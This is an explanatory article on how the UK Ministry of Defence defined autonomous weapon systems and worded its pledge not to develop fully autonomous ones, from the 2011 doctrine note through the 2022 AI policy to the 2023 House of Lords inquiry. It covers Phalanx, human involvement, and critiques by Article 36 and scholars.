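# The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons and its policy on them, 2011 to 2026

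## 2011 to 2017: autonomy defined as understanding intent

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can find, select and attack a target without a person deciding each step. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have never agreed on how little human involvement makes a weapon autonomous. The UK Ministry of Defence has said since at least 2017 that the country has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. The scope of this pledge depends on what "fully autonomous" means. For most of the 2010s, the Ministry set a very demanding standard, applying the term only to a machine that understands what its commander is trying to achieve. The Ministry showed some flexibility over this definition in 2018, as the campaign group Article 36 noted in *Shifting definitions* (2018), and abandoned it in 2022.

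The part people play in an attack varies between weapon systems. The crew of a Reaper, the armed drone that the Royal Air Force flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, chose the target on a screen and released the weapon themselves. Software can search an area and report what it finds, leaving a person to decide whether to attack. A ship's defensive gun may pick out and shoot down missiles while an operator watches, ready to stop it. Some weapons need no link to an operator. Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* gives the example of the Israeli-made Harpy, which flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. The only human control left by then is the limits on where and for how long it may fly.

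The functional definition classifies a weapon by what it does after someone switches it on, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its sensors register heat, movement, shape or a radar signature, and it attacks when the reading matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence and includes even mines. The US Department of Defense has used much the same test since 2012 and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, according to Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of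 Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which compares twelve official definitions.

### Doctrine, weapon reviews and the Geneva talks

The Ministry put its own definition in military doctrine, guidance that gives the armed forces a common way of thinking about operations but does not have the force of law. Joint Doctrine Publications are formally endorsed, while Joint Doctrine Notes skip some of the approval to meet an urgent need. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review of the 2011 note, the retired RAF officer Shields compared such notes to "markers in the sand" for later debate. According to its web page, the Ministry's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017) applied to service personnel and civilians who buy, operate or support unmanned aircraft. The Ministry also offered it to politicians, the media and the public as a guide to its thinking.

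The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) tied the meaning of "automated" and "autonomous" to UK policy on autonomous weapons and to the UK's reading of international law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the UK ratified in 1998, requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be lawful. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which also wrote the definitions, carry out the UK's reviews. These cover data links and targeting software as well as the warhead. The government does not publish the reviews, as the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013), so outsiders cannot see how the centre applies its own terms to a particular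 weapon.

Government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Enemark reports that disagreements over terminology have often delayed these talks, because some states insist on a broad meaning of autonomy and others on a narrow one. At the 2014 meeting, many speakers already considered the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention relevant to any definition, but the UK was using a different definition.

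### What the 2011 note demanded

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a short Joint Doctrine Note from May 2010, defined "automated" and "autonomous" systems. It was meant to settle vocabulary at a time when companies used the two words interchangeably. In March 2011, the ministry's Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), replaced it and kept both definitions. The notes define an automated system as one that follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, and an autonomous system as one that understands what its superiors want and works out how to achieve it.

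According to the Ministry's commentary, a system that "understands" would need the same understanding of a situation as a human being. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would respond to events at least as well as an aircraft with a crew. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development was close to meeting this standard. The Ministry expected manufacturers to start advertising systems with very complex control rules as autonomous. It told readers to keep calling these systems automated if it could be shown that they followed rules and lacked human levels of understanding.

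Under this definition, a machine could keep getting better at finding and hitting targets without ever counting as autonomous. The UK Ministry of Defence more or less predicted this in its chapter on technology, where it expected automated systems to become "broadly capable of the same levels of functionality" as self-aware ones while being easier to certify. The ministry also used its own terms inconsistently. In the legal chapter it classed Phalanx, a rapid-fire defensive gun, and the related C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as "fully automated", but eight pages later it gave C-RAM as its example of "autonomous weapon systems".

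The legal chapter also contains a passage that critics repeatedly cited. The Ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further. This would be "entirely legal", it wrote, if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law and met the rules of engagement. The Ministry was much more cautious in the next paragraph, where it wrote that judging proportionality and telling civilians from fighters would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which most estimates put between five and fifteen years away. But it thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" for easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings.

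The same paragraph contains the earliest version of the pledge in doctrine, that the Ministry "currently has no intention" of developing systems that work without human intervention in the chain of command and control over the weapon. This is weaker than the 2017 pledge because "currently" limits it to the present, but wider in scope because it applies to any weapon that works without human intervention, regardless of what the machine can understand. Ministers used similar language in Parliament. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever told the Lords that weapons "will always be under human control", and said in a written answer that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a human in the command decision. Article 36 welcomed these statements but asked how they could be reconciled with the "small technical step". It also asked what human control consisted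 of, since someone always sets some parameters for a machine's mission and doing so could hardly be enough by itself.

### The 2017 definition, clause by clause

Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, dated August 2017, gave the definitions the standing of formal doctrine. Apart from a couple of hyphens the wording had not changed in seven years, although the remark about self-awareness no longer accompanied it. Side by side, the UK Ministry of Defence's two definitions come to this:

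| | Automated system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| What guides it | Predefined rules, applied to sensor inputs | Understanding of "higher-level intent and direction", plus perception of its environment |
| Choice of action | The rules lead to an outcome | It decides on one course of action among several |
| Human oversight | Not mentioned | It does not depend on oversight and control, "although these may still be present" |
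| Predictability | Whoever knows the rules can predict the output | Overall activity predictable, individual actions perhaps not |

The definition depends almost entirely on understanding intent. In a paper for the CCW talks in 2016, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, the UK government explained that the machine would have to understand what a commander means to do "and perhaps more importantly why". An order to keep a road open for a convoy, for example, names no targets. A lieutenant who receives it works out what threatens the road, and may well hold fire on a legitimate target because a gun battle would close the road. A machine that only recognises enemy vehicles and shoots at them, even accurately, has not understood the order.

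Choosing among courses of action is a much easier requirement to meet on its own, since even a car's navigation unit chooses among routes. The 2017 definition makes it demanding by requiring the choice to be based on the system's understanding of intent.

Under the Ministry's definition, an autonomous system did not depend on human oversight, but a human could still supervise it. A machine fell outside the category if it lacked understanding, but not merely because it was supervised. On this point the UK was close to the United States, which also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and far from France, which in 2016 reserved the term LAWS for machines with no link at all to the chain of command.

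Some systems fit neither definition well. A system that has learned from data to recognise targets may behave in ways its makers cannot fully predict, so "automated" describes it poorly. It is not "autonomous" either, because it does not understand intent. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that such systems are either left in a grey area or classed as automatic, and that the legal and ethical problems they raise then go unexamined.

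Later in the publication, the UK Ministry of Defence gives a shorter definition. It describes "fully autonomous weapons systems" as machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. This version omits the remark that humans may still be present and the sentence on predictability. A reader who saw only this version might think that a system is not fully autonomous if an operator is watching it. However, the shorter version defines "fully autonomous", the term used in the pledge, while the main definition covers only an "autonomous system".

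### The pledge and the guarantee

The UK Ministry of Defence said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them". This pledge comes at the end of a paragraph that warns staff to check how other people use the word "autonomous", since some manufacturers apply it to products the UK military would call automated. The ministry added that fully autonomous systems did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all". This was less optimistic about the technology than the 2011 estimate of five to fifteen years, and it came about five years before chatbots that follow instructions in ordinary language reached the public. In the legal chapter, the pledge covers "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and omits the word "fully".

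The Ministry thought it was giving up little by forgoing fully autonomous systems, because commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely" to ask for systems that could limit their own decision-making. It expected better capability to come from "increasing automation, not autonomy", for instance through more help for pilots and aircraft better able to survive in contested airspace. It illustrated this with its 2011 example of the aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack, but without the sentence about the small technical step that had followed the example in 2011.

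Alongside the pledge, the UK Ministry of Defence made a second commitment, that UK weapons would always operate under human control, as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability. This applies to every weapon, including automated ones, so on paper it is much broader than the pledge. The Ministry acknowledged that some defensive systems can run in automatic mode, but gave the assurance that a person is always involved in setting their parameters. If that involvement is enough to meet the commitment, human control can end before the weapon has detected anything.

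### Phalanx under the two definitions

Phalanx, which has defended ships against incoming missiles since the 1980s, shows how much the definitions differ. C-RAM does similar work on land. In automatic mode, the sensors detect an approaching object, the software checks whether it fits the profile of a threat, and if it does, the gun fires. Nobody approves the individual shot, because there is no time. The UK Ministry of Defence says this shortage of time makes lawful use easier to demonstrate, and adds that the automatic modes exist only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, within very limited parameters.

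Under the 2017 definition the gun is automated, because it applies fixed rules to sensor readings and someone who knows the rules can predict what it will do when a missile approaches. It does not understand the ship's purpose or the captain's aims, and it could not decide to let something pass because that would be wiser in the circumstances.

Nothing in this description changes how Phalanx fits the functional definition, because once the crew has activated the automatic mode, the system selects a target and fires at it without further human intervention. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, the class that includes Phalanx, among weapons that already meet its definition or have modes that do. It considers the operator's power to cancel an attack a sensible safeguard, but still classes the weapon as autonomous. Norway also looked at function, but in 2017 it excluded existing weapons that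 are highly automatic but operate within tight limits of space and time. By the ICRC's definition, the UK already possessed autonomous weapons when the Ministry wrote its pledge. The pledge is then true only under the stricter definition, or if the word "fully" is read as excluding weapons like Phalanx.

### The Ministry's reasons and the main objection

The UK Ministry of Defence's oldest reason for distinguishing autonomous systems from automated ones was predictability. Lawyers reviewing a weapon need to know what it will do. In 2010 the Ministry noted that it had procedures for clearing automated systems for military use, but that autonomous ones might be hard to clear under existing law because nobody could reliably predict their actions.

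Accountability also depends on predictability. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence placed legal responsibility with the last person to order an activity; by 2017 it had added that the government and the chain of command may share it. Holding people responsible is fair only if the weapon keeps behaving as they expected after they gave the order. The Ministry admitted that this assumption weakens as systems grow more complex and run for longer, and judged that predictability would probably fall as the mission and its surroundings became more complicated. It therefore wanted some supervision throughout long missions in complex settings. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the definitions. An aircraft that only follows rules, sent out for a day over a crowded coast, would raise the same concern about predictability that was supposed to distinguish autonomous systems.

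Existing defensive weapons were a more practical reason for a narrow definition. Calling Phalanx autonomous would put a gun that has protected ships' crews for decades in the same category as the weapons campaigners want to ban. This concern has some merit, but a broad definition need not lead to a broad ban. The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and supervision. Phalanx, as the Ministry describes it, could probably meet most of those limits.

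Within days of publication, Article 36 raised the main objection in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It credited the Ministry with acknowledging that other states define autonomy differently, but wrote that the pledge would be very welcome if the definition behind it "was not so far-fetched". The Ministry itself forecast that the weapons it was ruling out might never exist. The pledge also left the UK free to develop systems in which computers repeatedly choose the targets, as long as no designer claimed that the computers understood intent.

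An aircraft that circles over a stretch of desert for six hours and fires on whatever matches the profile of a certain tank would be autonomous under the functional definition. Under the 2017 definition it would be automated, or at least not autonomous, so the pledge would not cover it. The guarantee of human control might, but the UK Ministry of Defence never stated whether having people set the area, hours and type of target is enough control for an attacking weapon, as it is for a defensive one. Lord Astor's 2013 assurance about offensive systems seems to rule out such an aircraft.

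Scholars have since reached much the same view. Enemark takes the UK definition to cover only systems run by highly sophisticated AI that may emerge in the future. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objects that it set a technical bar that may be unattainable and departed from the definitions of many other states. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that defining weapons before they are invented can allow regulation to precede the technology. The ICRC, for example, counts the ban on blinding lasers, agreed before such weapons had spread, among the most effective of its kind. But engineers could make blinding lasers, and anyone could tell whether a state had made one. The Ministry had renounced machines that understand intent without offering any test by which outsiders, or its own weapon reviewers, could tell whether a machine did so.

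## 2018 to 2022: from a definition of machines to a test of human involvement

In April 2018, seven months after the Ministry published the 2017 definition, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence told the government to replace it. The committee had gathered evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months, Army Technology reported. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, covered AI across British life and dealt only briefly with autonomous weapons. It called the UK definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited the UK's part in international debates, weakened its claim to moral leadership and made it harder for states to agree on any definition.

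The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to write a definition "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world", and gave the government eight months. But the rest of the world had no single definition to copy. France's was about as demanding as the UK's, and Taddeo and Blanchard describe China's as very narrow too. The committee had a stronger case for changing the criterion, because the UK's definition depended on what the machine understands, while most of its partners considered whether a person intervenes before the weapon attacks.

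That June, the UK Government replied that the Ministry had "no plans to change the definition" because the expert group in Geneva had not yet agreed on one. The Ministry gave the same reason in a later written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The reason was accurate, but it did not address the committee's complaint that the UK's own wording was an obstacle to agreement.

### A looser use of the word in 2018

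The Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18) in May 2018, between the committee's report and the government's reply. It is a planning document about how the armed forces might combine people with robots and AI up to 2035. Its glossary kept the 2017 definition, but in a two-page annex the Ministry accepted that there was no agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, and that people use "autonomous" in several ways.

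The Ministry wrote that engineers and soldiers often call a system autonomous if it can do its job without continuous human control, however simple it is, so even a landmine can qualify. In ethical and legal debates, the word tends to mean agency and independent decision-making, and arguably applies only to sentient beings. The Ministry wrote that no machine would have this second kind of autonomy in the foreseeable future, because "all machines will function because of some human initiation to undertake a task". But someone switches on or launches every weapon, so by this standard no weapon could be autonomous, whatever it did afterwards.

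The Ministry thought it was often more useful to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A drone might fly itself, suggest targets and wait for permission to fire, and its operators could adjust how autonomous each function was separately. Planners would then have to decide how much human control each function needed in a given situation, but they would not first have to decide whether the whole machine was autonomous.

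This is why Article 36 read the note as a sign of flexibility. It called the shift subtle, stressed that the Ministry had neither rejected the old definition nor written a new one, and advised the UK not to rush into writing one. States at the UN talks were starting to agree that human control should be the central issue, so Article 36 thought the Ministry would do more good by stating what control people must keep over the choice of targets and the use of force. It credited the change to pressure from Parliament and civil society. The lobbying before 2018 could plausibly have had this effect, but the Ministry had probably written most of the sixty-page note before the Lords committee reported.

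The Ministry also had its own reasons to distrust definitions. In the note, the Ministry described how Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI replaced human decision-making. The law accidentally restricted sales of ordinary cars with crash avoidance or anti-lock brakes, and the state soon repealed it. A broad definition of autonomous weapons could similarly include Phalanx. When the Ministry restated the pledge in the note, it added in brackets that systems such as Phalanx were "very highly automated".

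### The phrase "human involvement"

The Ministry seems to have used its later test, "context-appropriate human involvement", in Parliament shortly before publishing the policy that made it prominent. In written answer HL5479, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Ministry called its position on fully autonomous weapons "clear and unchanged" and repeated the pledge. It then promised "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" whenever it deployed autonomous weapon systems. The question was probably asked before May 2022, when a new session of Parliament opened. It addresses "Her Majesty's Government", so it dates from September 2022 at the latest. The Lords restart their question numbering each session, and the new session had only reached HL2086 by 5 September.

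The answer also shows how much the Ministry's use of "autonomous" had changed since 2017, when it reserved the word for machines that understand intent. It was now describing how it would behave when deploying autonomous weapons. Only the word "fully" distinguished the weapons the UK renounced from those it might use. The pledge now meant something different, even though its wording was unchanged, as the Ministry wrote.

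### AI in weapons under the 2022 policy

On 15 June 2022 the Ministry published the Defence AI Strategy, which explained why it wanted AI throughout the armed forces and who would be in charge of introducing it. A companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), covered how to do this safely, lawfully and ethically. The Ministry wanted its rules to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It compared AI to electricity on a new ship, where planners start with what the ship should do and leave the safety of the wiring until design and manufacture. It wanted to treat AI the same way and avoid setting limits too early, because technology might soon make them out of date.

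The Ministry applied this approach to weapons as well, and wrote that it did "not rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems". The comparison with electricity is weakest here, because wiring a ship doesn't raise the question of who decides to kill. The Ministry's one condition was that weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" must have context-appropriate human involvement. The ICRC and others use these same functions to define an autonomous weapon, so the Ministry was now setting a rule for the weapons covered by the functional definition without adopting that definition.

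Human involvement can take two forms under the policy. One is real-time supervision, in which a person watches the weapon and can step in. The other is "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", in which people set limits before use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, and nobody needs to be watching when the weapon fires.

The Ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire "faster than a human could react". Requiring a person to supervise them in real time could then get the crew killed. The crew would still control the system by deciding when to switch it on and what it may treat as a threat.

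This is an easy case, because the targets are missiles and the system is defending its own ship. But the Ministry did not limit the second form of control to defensive weapons. The 2022 policy would therefore allow the aircraft that hunts tanks over a stretch of desert, if the Ministry judged the limits on its area, time and targets appropriate to the context. The 2017 doctrine had left the status of such an aircraft in doubt.

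The Ministry wrote that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and made teams of people and machines its default. It would decide the degree of autonomy and the type of control case by case, as systematically as in legal weapon reviews, but it did not describe a procedure. Its 2018 note had warned that AI might filter information so heavily that an operator had only one rational choice, producing "the illusion of a human made decision". An operator who approves every strike using such filtered information may have less real control than one who sets tight limits in advance.

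### The ethical principles and the advisory panel

The policy also contains five ethical principles, which the Ministry drew up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. They apply to all military AI, from office software to weapons:

- **Human-centricity:** staff must weigh a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action.
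- **Responsibility:** it must be clear who answers for a system and how people control it.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** staff must look for unintended harms and reduce them.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The responsibility principle matters most for weapons. It requires staff to set out how people control a system and where that control ends. The official or officer accountable for the system should not accept it unless they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". The UK Ministry of Defence also calls the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". This is hard to reconcile with the ship example, unless the judgement the crew exercises when setting the parameters is enough. The understanding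 principle has a similar allowance for AI whose workings nobody can fully explain. Auditing the system's outputs is enough if the audit satisfies the people formally accountable for the system.

An AI Ethics Advisory Panel helped shape these principles. The Ministry set it up to advise its second permanent secretary, who was the senior official responsible for AI ethics and also chaired the panel. The panel had no power to make decisions and had met three times by June 2022. Its 15 members included two informed critics of the Ministry's definition: Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, whose critique of the 2017 version, written with Blanchard, appeared two months later. But according to Annex B of the policy, the panel had no part in creating the policy on LAWS, which replaced the definition.

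### The wording of Annex C

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its position on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the one-page Annex C. The annex begins by calling autonomy in weapons one of the most significant concerns about military AI, and notes the long debate at the UN.

It then explains what autonomy is. AI can let systems, including weapons, decide and act "to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using what they know and a changing awareness of their situation. This is almost exactly NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which Taddeo and Blanchard include in their comparison. The Ministry left out the ending, in which the system follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". Unpredictability had been the Ministry's oldest reason for treating autonomous systems differently, and an earlier part of the policy still lists it among the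 challenges of AI.

The Ministry then warns that this kind of autonomy could lead to weapons that attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It calls this "not acceptable" and repeats the pledge almost word for word, but does not define "fully autonomous".

In the following paragraph, the Ministry states its belief that AI in weapons "can and must be used lawfully and ethically", then opposes creating or using systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Meaningful" comes from the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", but the Ministry applies it to "involvement", a vaguer word than "control". "Throughout their lifecycle" requires people to be involved in design and testing as well as in use, but it might also let the Ministry count careful design towards the involvement a weapon needs.

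The Ministry then says that weapons without appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law, or the UK's own values. This is the firmest sentence in the annex, because it makes a lack of such involvement a legal defect as well as a policy concern. The paragraph ends with a commitment that people will remain responsible and accountable however autonomous a weapon is, and that the UK will always establish who has authority over it.

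The rest of the annex is about diplomacy. The Ministry expects states to struggle to agree on technical definitions of "full or partial autonomy", and wants any agreement to include all the key actors and to survive changes in technology. It prefers setting norms on how to use weapons and identifying the characteristics that would make it impossible for a weapon to comply with the law. It names the CCW as its main forum.

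### What the pledge covers after 2022

The dash between "That is not acceptable" and the pledge naturally suggests that a fully autonomous weapon is one without context-appropriate human involvement. On that reading, the pledge would be much wider than in 2017, because a machine would no longer have to understand anything to fall under it. A simple drone that searched an entire country for radar signals for a week could be covered if nobody had set sensible limits on it. Answer HL5479 supports this reading because it pairs the pledge with the promise of human involvement.

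Three months later, the Ministry gave the term a narrower meaning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022), dated September 2022, is the successor to the 2017 doctrine, which the UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn. It defines "autonomous" in NATO's full wording, and describes fully autonomous weapons as "systems with no human involvement at all". The three documents compare as follows:

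| | 2017 doctrine | Annex C, June 2022 | *UK Air Power*, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Understands intent and chooses a course of action | Decides and acts towards goals within set parameters | The same, by a potentially unpredictable course of action |
| Fully autonomous | Understands intent and does not depend on human oversight | Not defined | No human involvement at all |
| Human role | Weapons always under human control; people set the parameters of automatic modes | Meaningful and context-appropriate involvement throughout the lifecycle | As in 2017 |

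If "fully autonomous" means no human involvement at all, the pledge does not cover a weapon with some human involvement but too little. It also leaves out nearly every other weapon anyone would build, since a person has to launch it. A weapon with too little human involvement would still be unacceptable under Annex C, but the pledge would add nothing. *UK Air Power* is not careful on this point. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence defines automated systems as predictable, then one page later worries about the unpredictable decisions of a "fully automated" system.

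The Ministry may have dropped the old definition because of its rules on terminology. Its *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) says that staff should use a NATO definition where a suitable one exists, and the UK's own list only where it does not. The 2018 note had cited this list as the source of the intent-based definition, but the September 2023 edition has no entry for "autonomous system". In the same edition, the Ministry cancelled other entries, such as "no-fire area", because NATO had agreed its own. By late 2022 the Ministry shared a definition of autonomy with its allies, which was part of what the Lords committee had asked for in 2018, but it still had no definition of an autonomous weapon.

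The wider reading of the pledge has a different problem because the Ministry decides what human involvement is appropriate. It would judge that any weapon it chose to field had enough, so the pledge comes close to a promise not to build weapons it considers unacceptable.

A standard can depend on context and still have content. Negligence law requires reasonable care without listing every careless act, and humanitarian law forbids excessive harm to civilians without giving a number. But a court decides whether a defendant in a negligence case took enough care, while the Ministry's own lawyers review its weapons and do not publish the results. Humanitarian law limits what they can call appropriate, so the test is not completely circular. The Ministry could have made the test firmer by describing a weapon that would fail it. It gave no such example, though it did say that the ship's defences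 could pass without real-time supervision. The wider reading fits the words of Annex C better, but it restrains the Ministry very little without a stated minimum of human involvement.

### The campaign's response and the question of guidance

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign reached a similar view in their first response, published as Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the removal of the language about understanding intent, which they called "sci-fi-esque" and said had drawn attention away from weapons close to production. They also thought it significant that the Ministry recognised a limit on what machines should do and accepted ethics as well as law as a basis for setting it.

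The campaigners' main criticism was that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything". They wanted the policy to require human control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, and human understanding of the target profiles that trigger it. The Ministry had mentioned operational parameters without specifying which ones people must set, or how tightly. The campaigners also pointed out that the Ministry had raised no particular concern in the policy about weapons that automatically fire on people, which the ICRC wanted states to reject. This is a serious gap, because the ship example involves only missiles and does not show how the test would apply to a human target.

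The campaign complained that the Ministry had written the policy without public consultation and was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". The Ministry had consulted widely on its ethical principles, but it excluded its own advisory panel from the LAWS policy, which supports the complaint on weapons. The campaigners did see one advantage in the vagueness, since little in the policy would stop the UK from joining a treaty process led by other countries.

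On 5 September 2022, a member of the Lords asked whether the Ministry would further explain context-appropriate human involvement, so that officials and officers had operational guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. The defence minister Baroness Goldie replied on 20 September, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), that officials and military colleagues were "currently exploring processes" for putting the policy into practice, including "further elaboration" of the phrase. She gave no date and did not commit to publishing the result. On particular weapons, she referred to the legal reviews, whose findings feed into the instructions for using each system. Officers would therefore learn the limits for weapons the lawyers had already reviewed, but teams designing new ones still had no stated minimum level of human involvement to work to.

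## 2023 and 2024: the House of Lords calls for a working definition

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee to study AI in weapon systems. Lord Clement-Jones had suggested it, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of parliamentary debates. He had chaired the 2018 committee whose advice on the definition the government rejected. The new chair was Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the Commons Defence Committee. Members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former chief of the defence staff. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an account of the inquiry by the campaign group Drone Wars. Members also visited Cambridge, Scotland and the forces' joint headquarters at Northwood.

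The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The report contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, which the UK Government reprinted with its answers in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

In its online summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee agreed with the government's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" but wrote that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", meaning that the Ministry had published good principles in 2022 but had done too little to put them into practice. In September 2023, fifteen months after the policy appeared, the Bishop of Coventry asked how the ethical principles worked in operations. Paul Lincoln, the official responsible for them, replied that the Ministry was still writing the instructions for developers, according to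 the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The government had also described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case".

### Why the Ministry would not define the term

The Ministry gave the committee two reasons for not defining autonomous weapons. It said that terms like "autonomous weapons" "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", presumably because many people take them to mean killer robots. It also said that a narrow definition could soon go out of date in a fast-moving field and "inadvertently hinder progress in international discussions". In 2018 its reason had been that the experts in Geneva had not agreed on a definition.

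The committee replied that other states and organisations had adopted "flexible, technology-agnostic definitions" and that it saw no good reason why the UK could not do the same. Such a definition describes what a weapon does, so a new type of software does not make it obsolete. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Georgia Hinds of the ICRC agreed with the government that definitions tied to technology would quickly become redundant, and gave this as a reason to define weapons by function. The American definition supports the committee's view, since it has changed little since 2012. Lord Lisvane told Naval Technology, in *Lords MOD need complete reset for AI and autonomous weapons*, that states could agree on how to amend the wording if something wholly unforeseen appeared.

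Mariarosaria Taddeo, who sat on the Ministry's ethics panel, argued in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 27 April that overly demanding definitions do harm. Taddeo said states had set "almost sci-fi requirements", which left them free to develop and test weapons without having to call them autonomous.

The Ministry was more open to a definition in oral evidence than it had been in writing. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that autonomous weapons were not necessarily difficult to define, but that a "very rigid definition" could have unintended consequences. He read out the American definition, called it helpful, and said that the UK had referred to it that year in a joint submission with the United States to the UN. Lincoln thought a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too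 constraining. The Ministry had printed NATO's definition of "autonomous" in its air power doctrine a year before the session, but when Lord Clement-Jones asked about NATO's definition, Cartlidge answered "Pass" and doubted that one existed. He had a copy by the end of the session.

### The proposed definitions

The committee asked the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". "Fully" autonomous weapon systems would be those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and do so "without further intervention by an operator". "Partially" autonomous systems would have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions such as recognising or attacking a target.

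The committee's wording for "fully" autonomous systems is very close to the American definition, which Watts had urged the UK to follow. But the US Department of Defense uses its definition for autonomous weapons in general, while the committee used similar wording to define "fully" autonomous, the term on which the UK's pledge depends.

Phalanx in automatic mode appears to meet the committee's definition, as it meets the ICRC's, because nobody has to act once the crew has switched it on. It can use "lethal force" because it can defend a ship against aircraft, which may have pilots, even if shooting down a missile with nobody on board does not count. The gun also has autonomy in the functions listed under "partially" autonomous. The committee did not explain where partial autonomy ends, but a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets on its own must surely be past that point.

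Under that definition, the UK would possess a fully autonomous weapon system, so the pledge could not stand as worded. The promise not to develop such systems might survive, since the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns come from the American company Raytheon. The government could have adopted the definition and rewritten the pledge, for example with an exception for missile defences. The committee did not suggest this. It did not mention Phalanx or explain what should happen to the pledge in any of its 36 conclusions and recommendations. The US does not have this problem, because its directive regulates autonomous weapons rather than renouncing them.

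### What witnesses told the committee about Phalanx

At a hearing in April 2023, Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister, described Phalanx as an autonomous weapon "working today" and asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether the Royal Navy should scrap it. Coyle replied that missile defences already operated under humanitarian law, and that a ban should cover autonomous weapons that target people. When Lord Lisvane pressed for a clear answer, Coyle said she would ban the system "if it is targeting humans". On this view, Phalanx can be an autonomous weapon and still be acceptable, at least against missiles.

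Cartlidge himself raised Phalanx in September as an example of context-appropriate human involvement. The gun works only if a commanding officer decides the situation calls for it and has it switched on. He said it would be fully autonomous if it "could just choose to come on and engage". Lord Fairfax of Cameron then asked about a lawful weapon with no human involvement, "like Phalanx is once it is turned on". Cartlidge answered that the earlier human involvement meant Phalanx had only "elements of autonomy". Lincoln added that people had also programmed the scenarios in which it would fire.

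The Ministry was therefore using a definition of "fully autonomous" while declining to adopt one. Its definition took into account everything people had done before the weapon started working, including designing it and switching it on, whereas the committee's considers only what happens after activation. Like the wording in *UK Air Power*, the minister's standard left almost every weapon outside the pledge.

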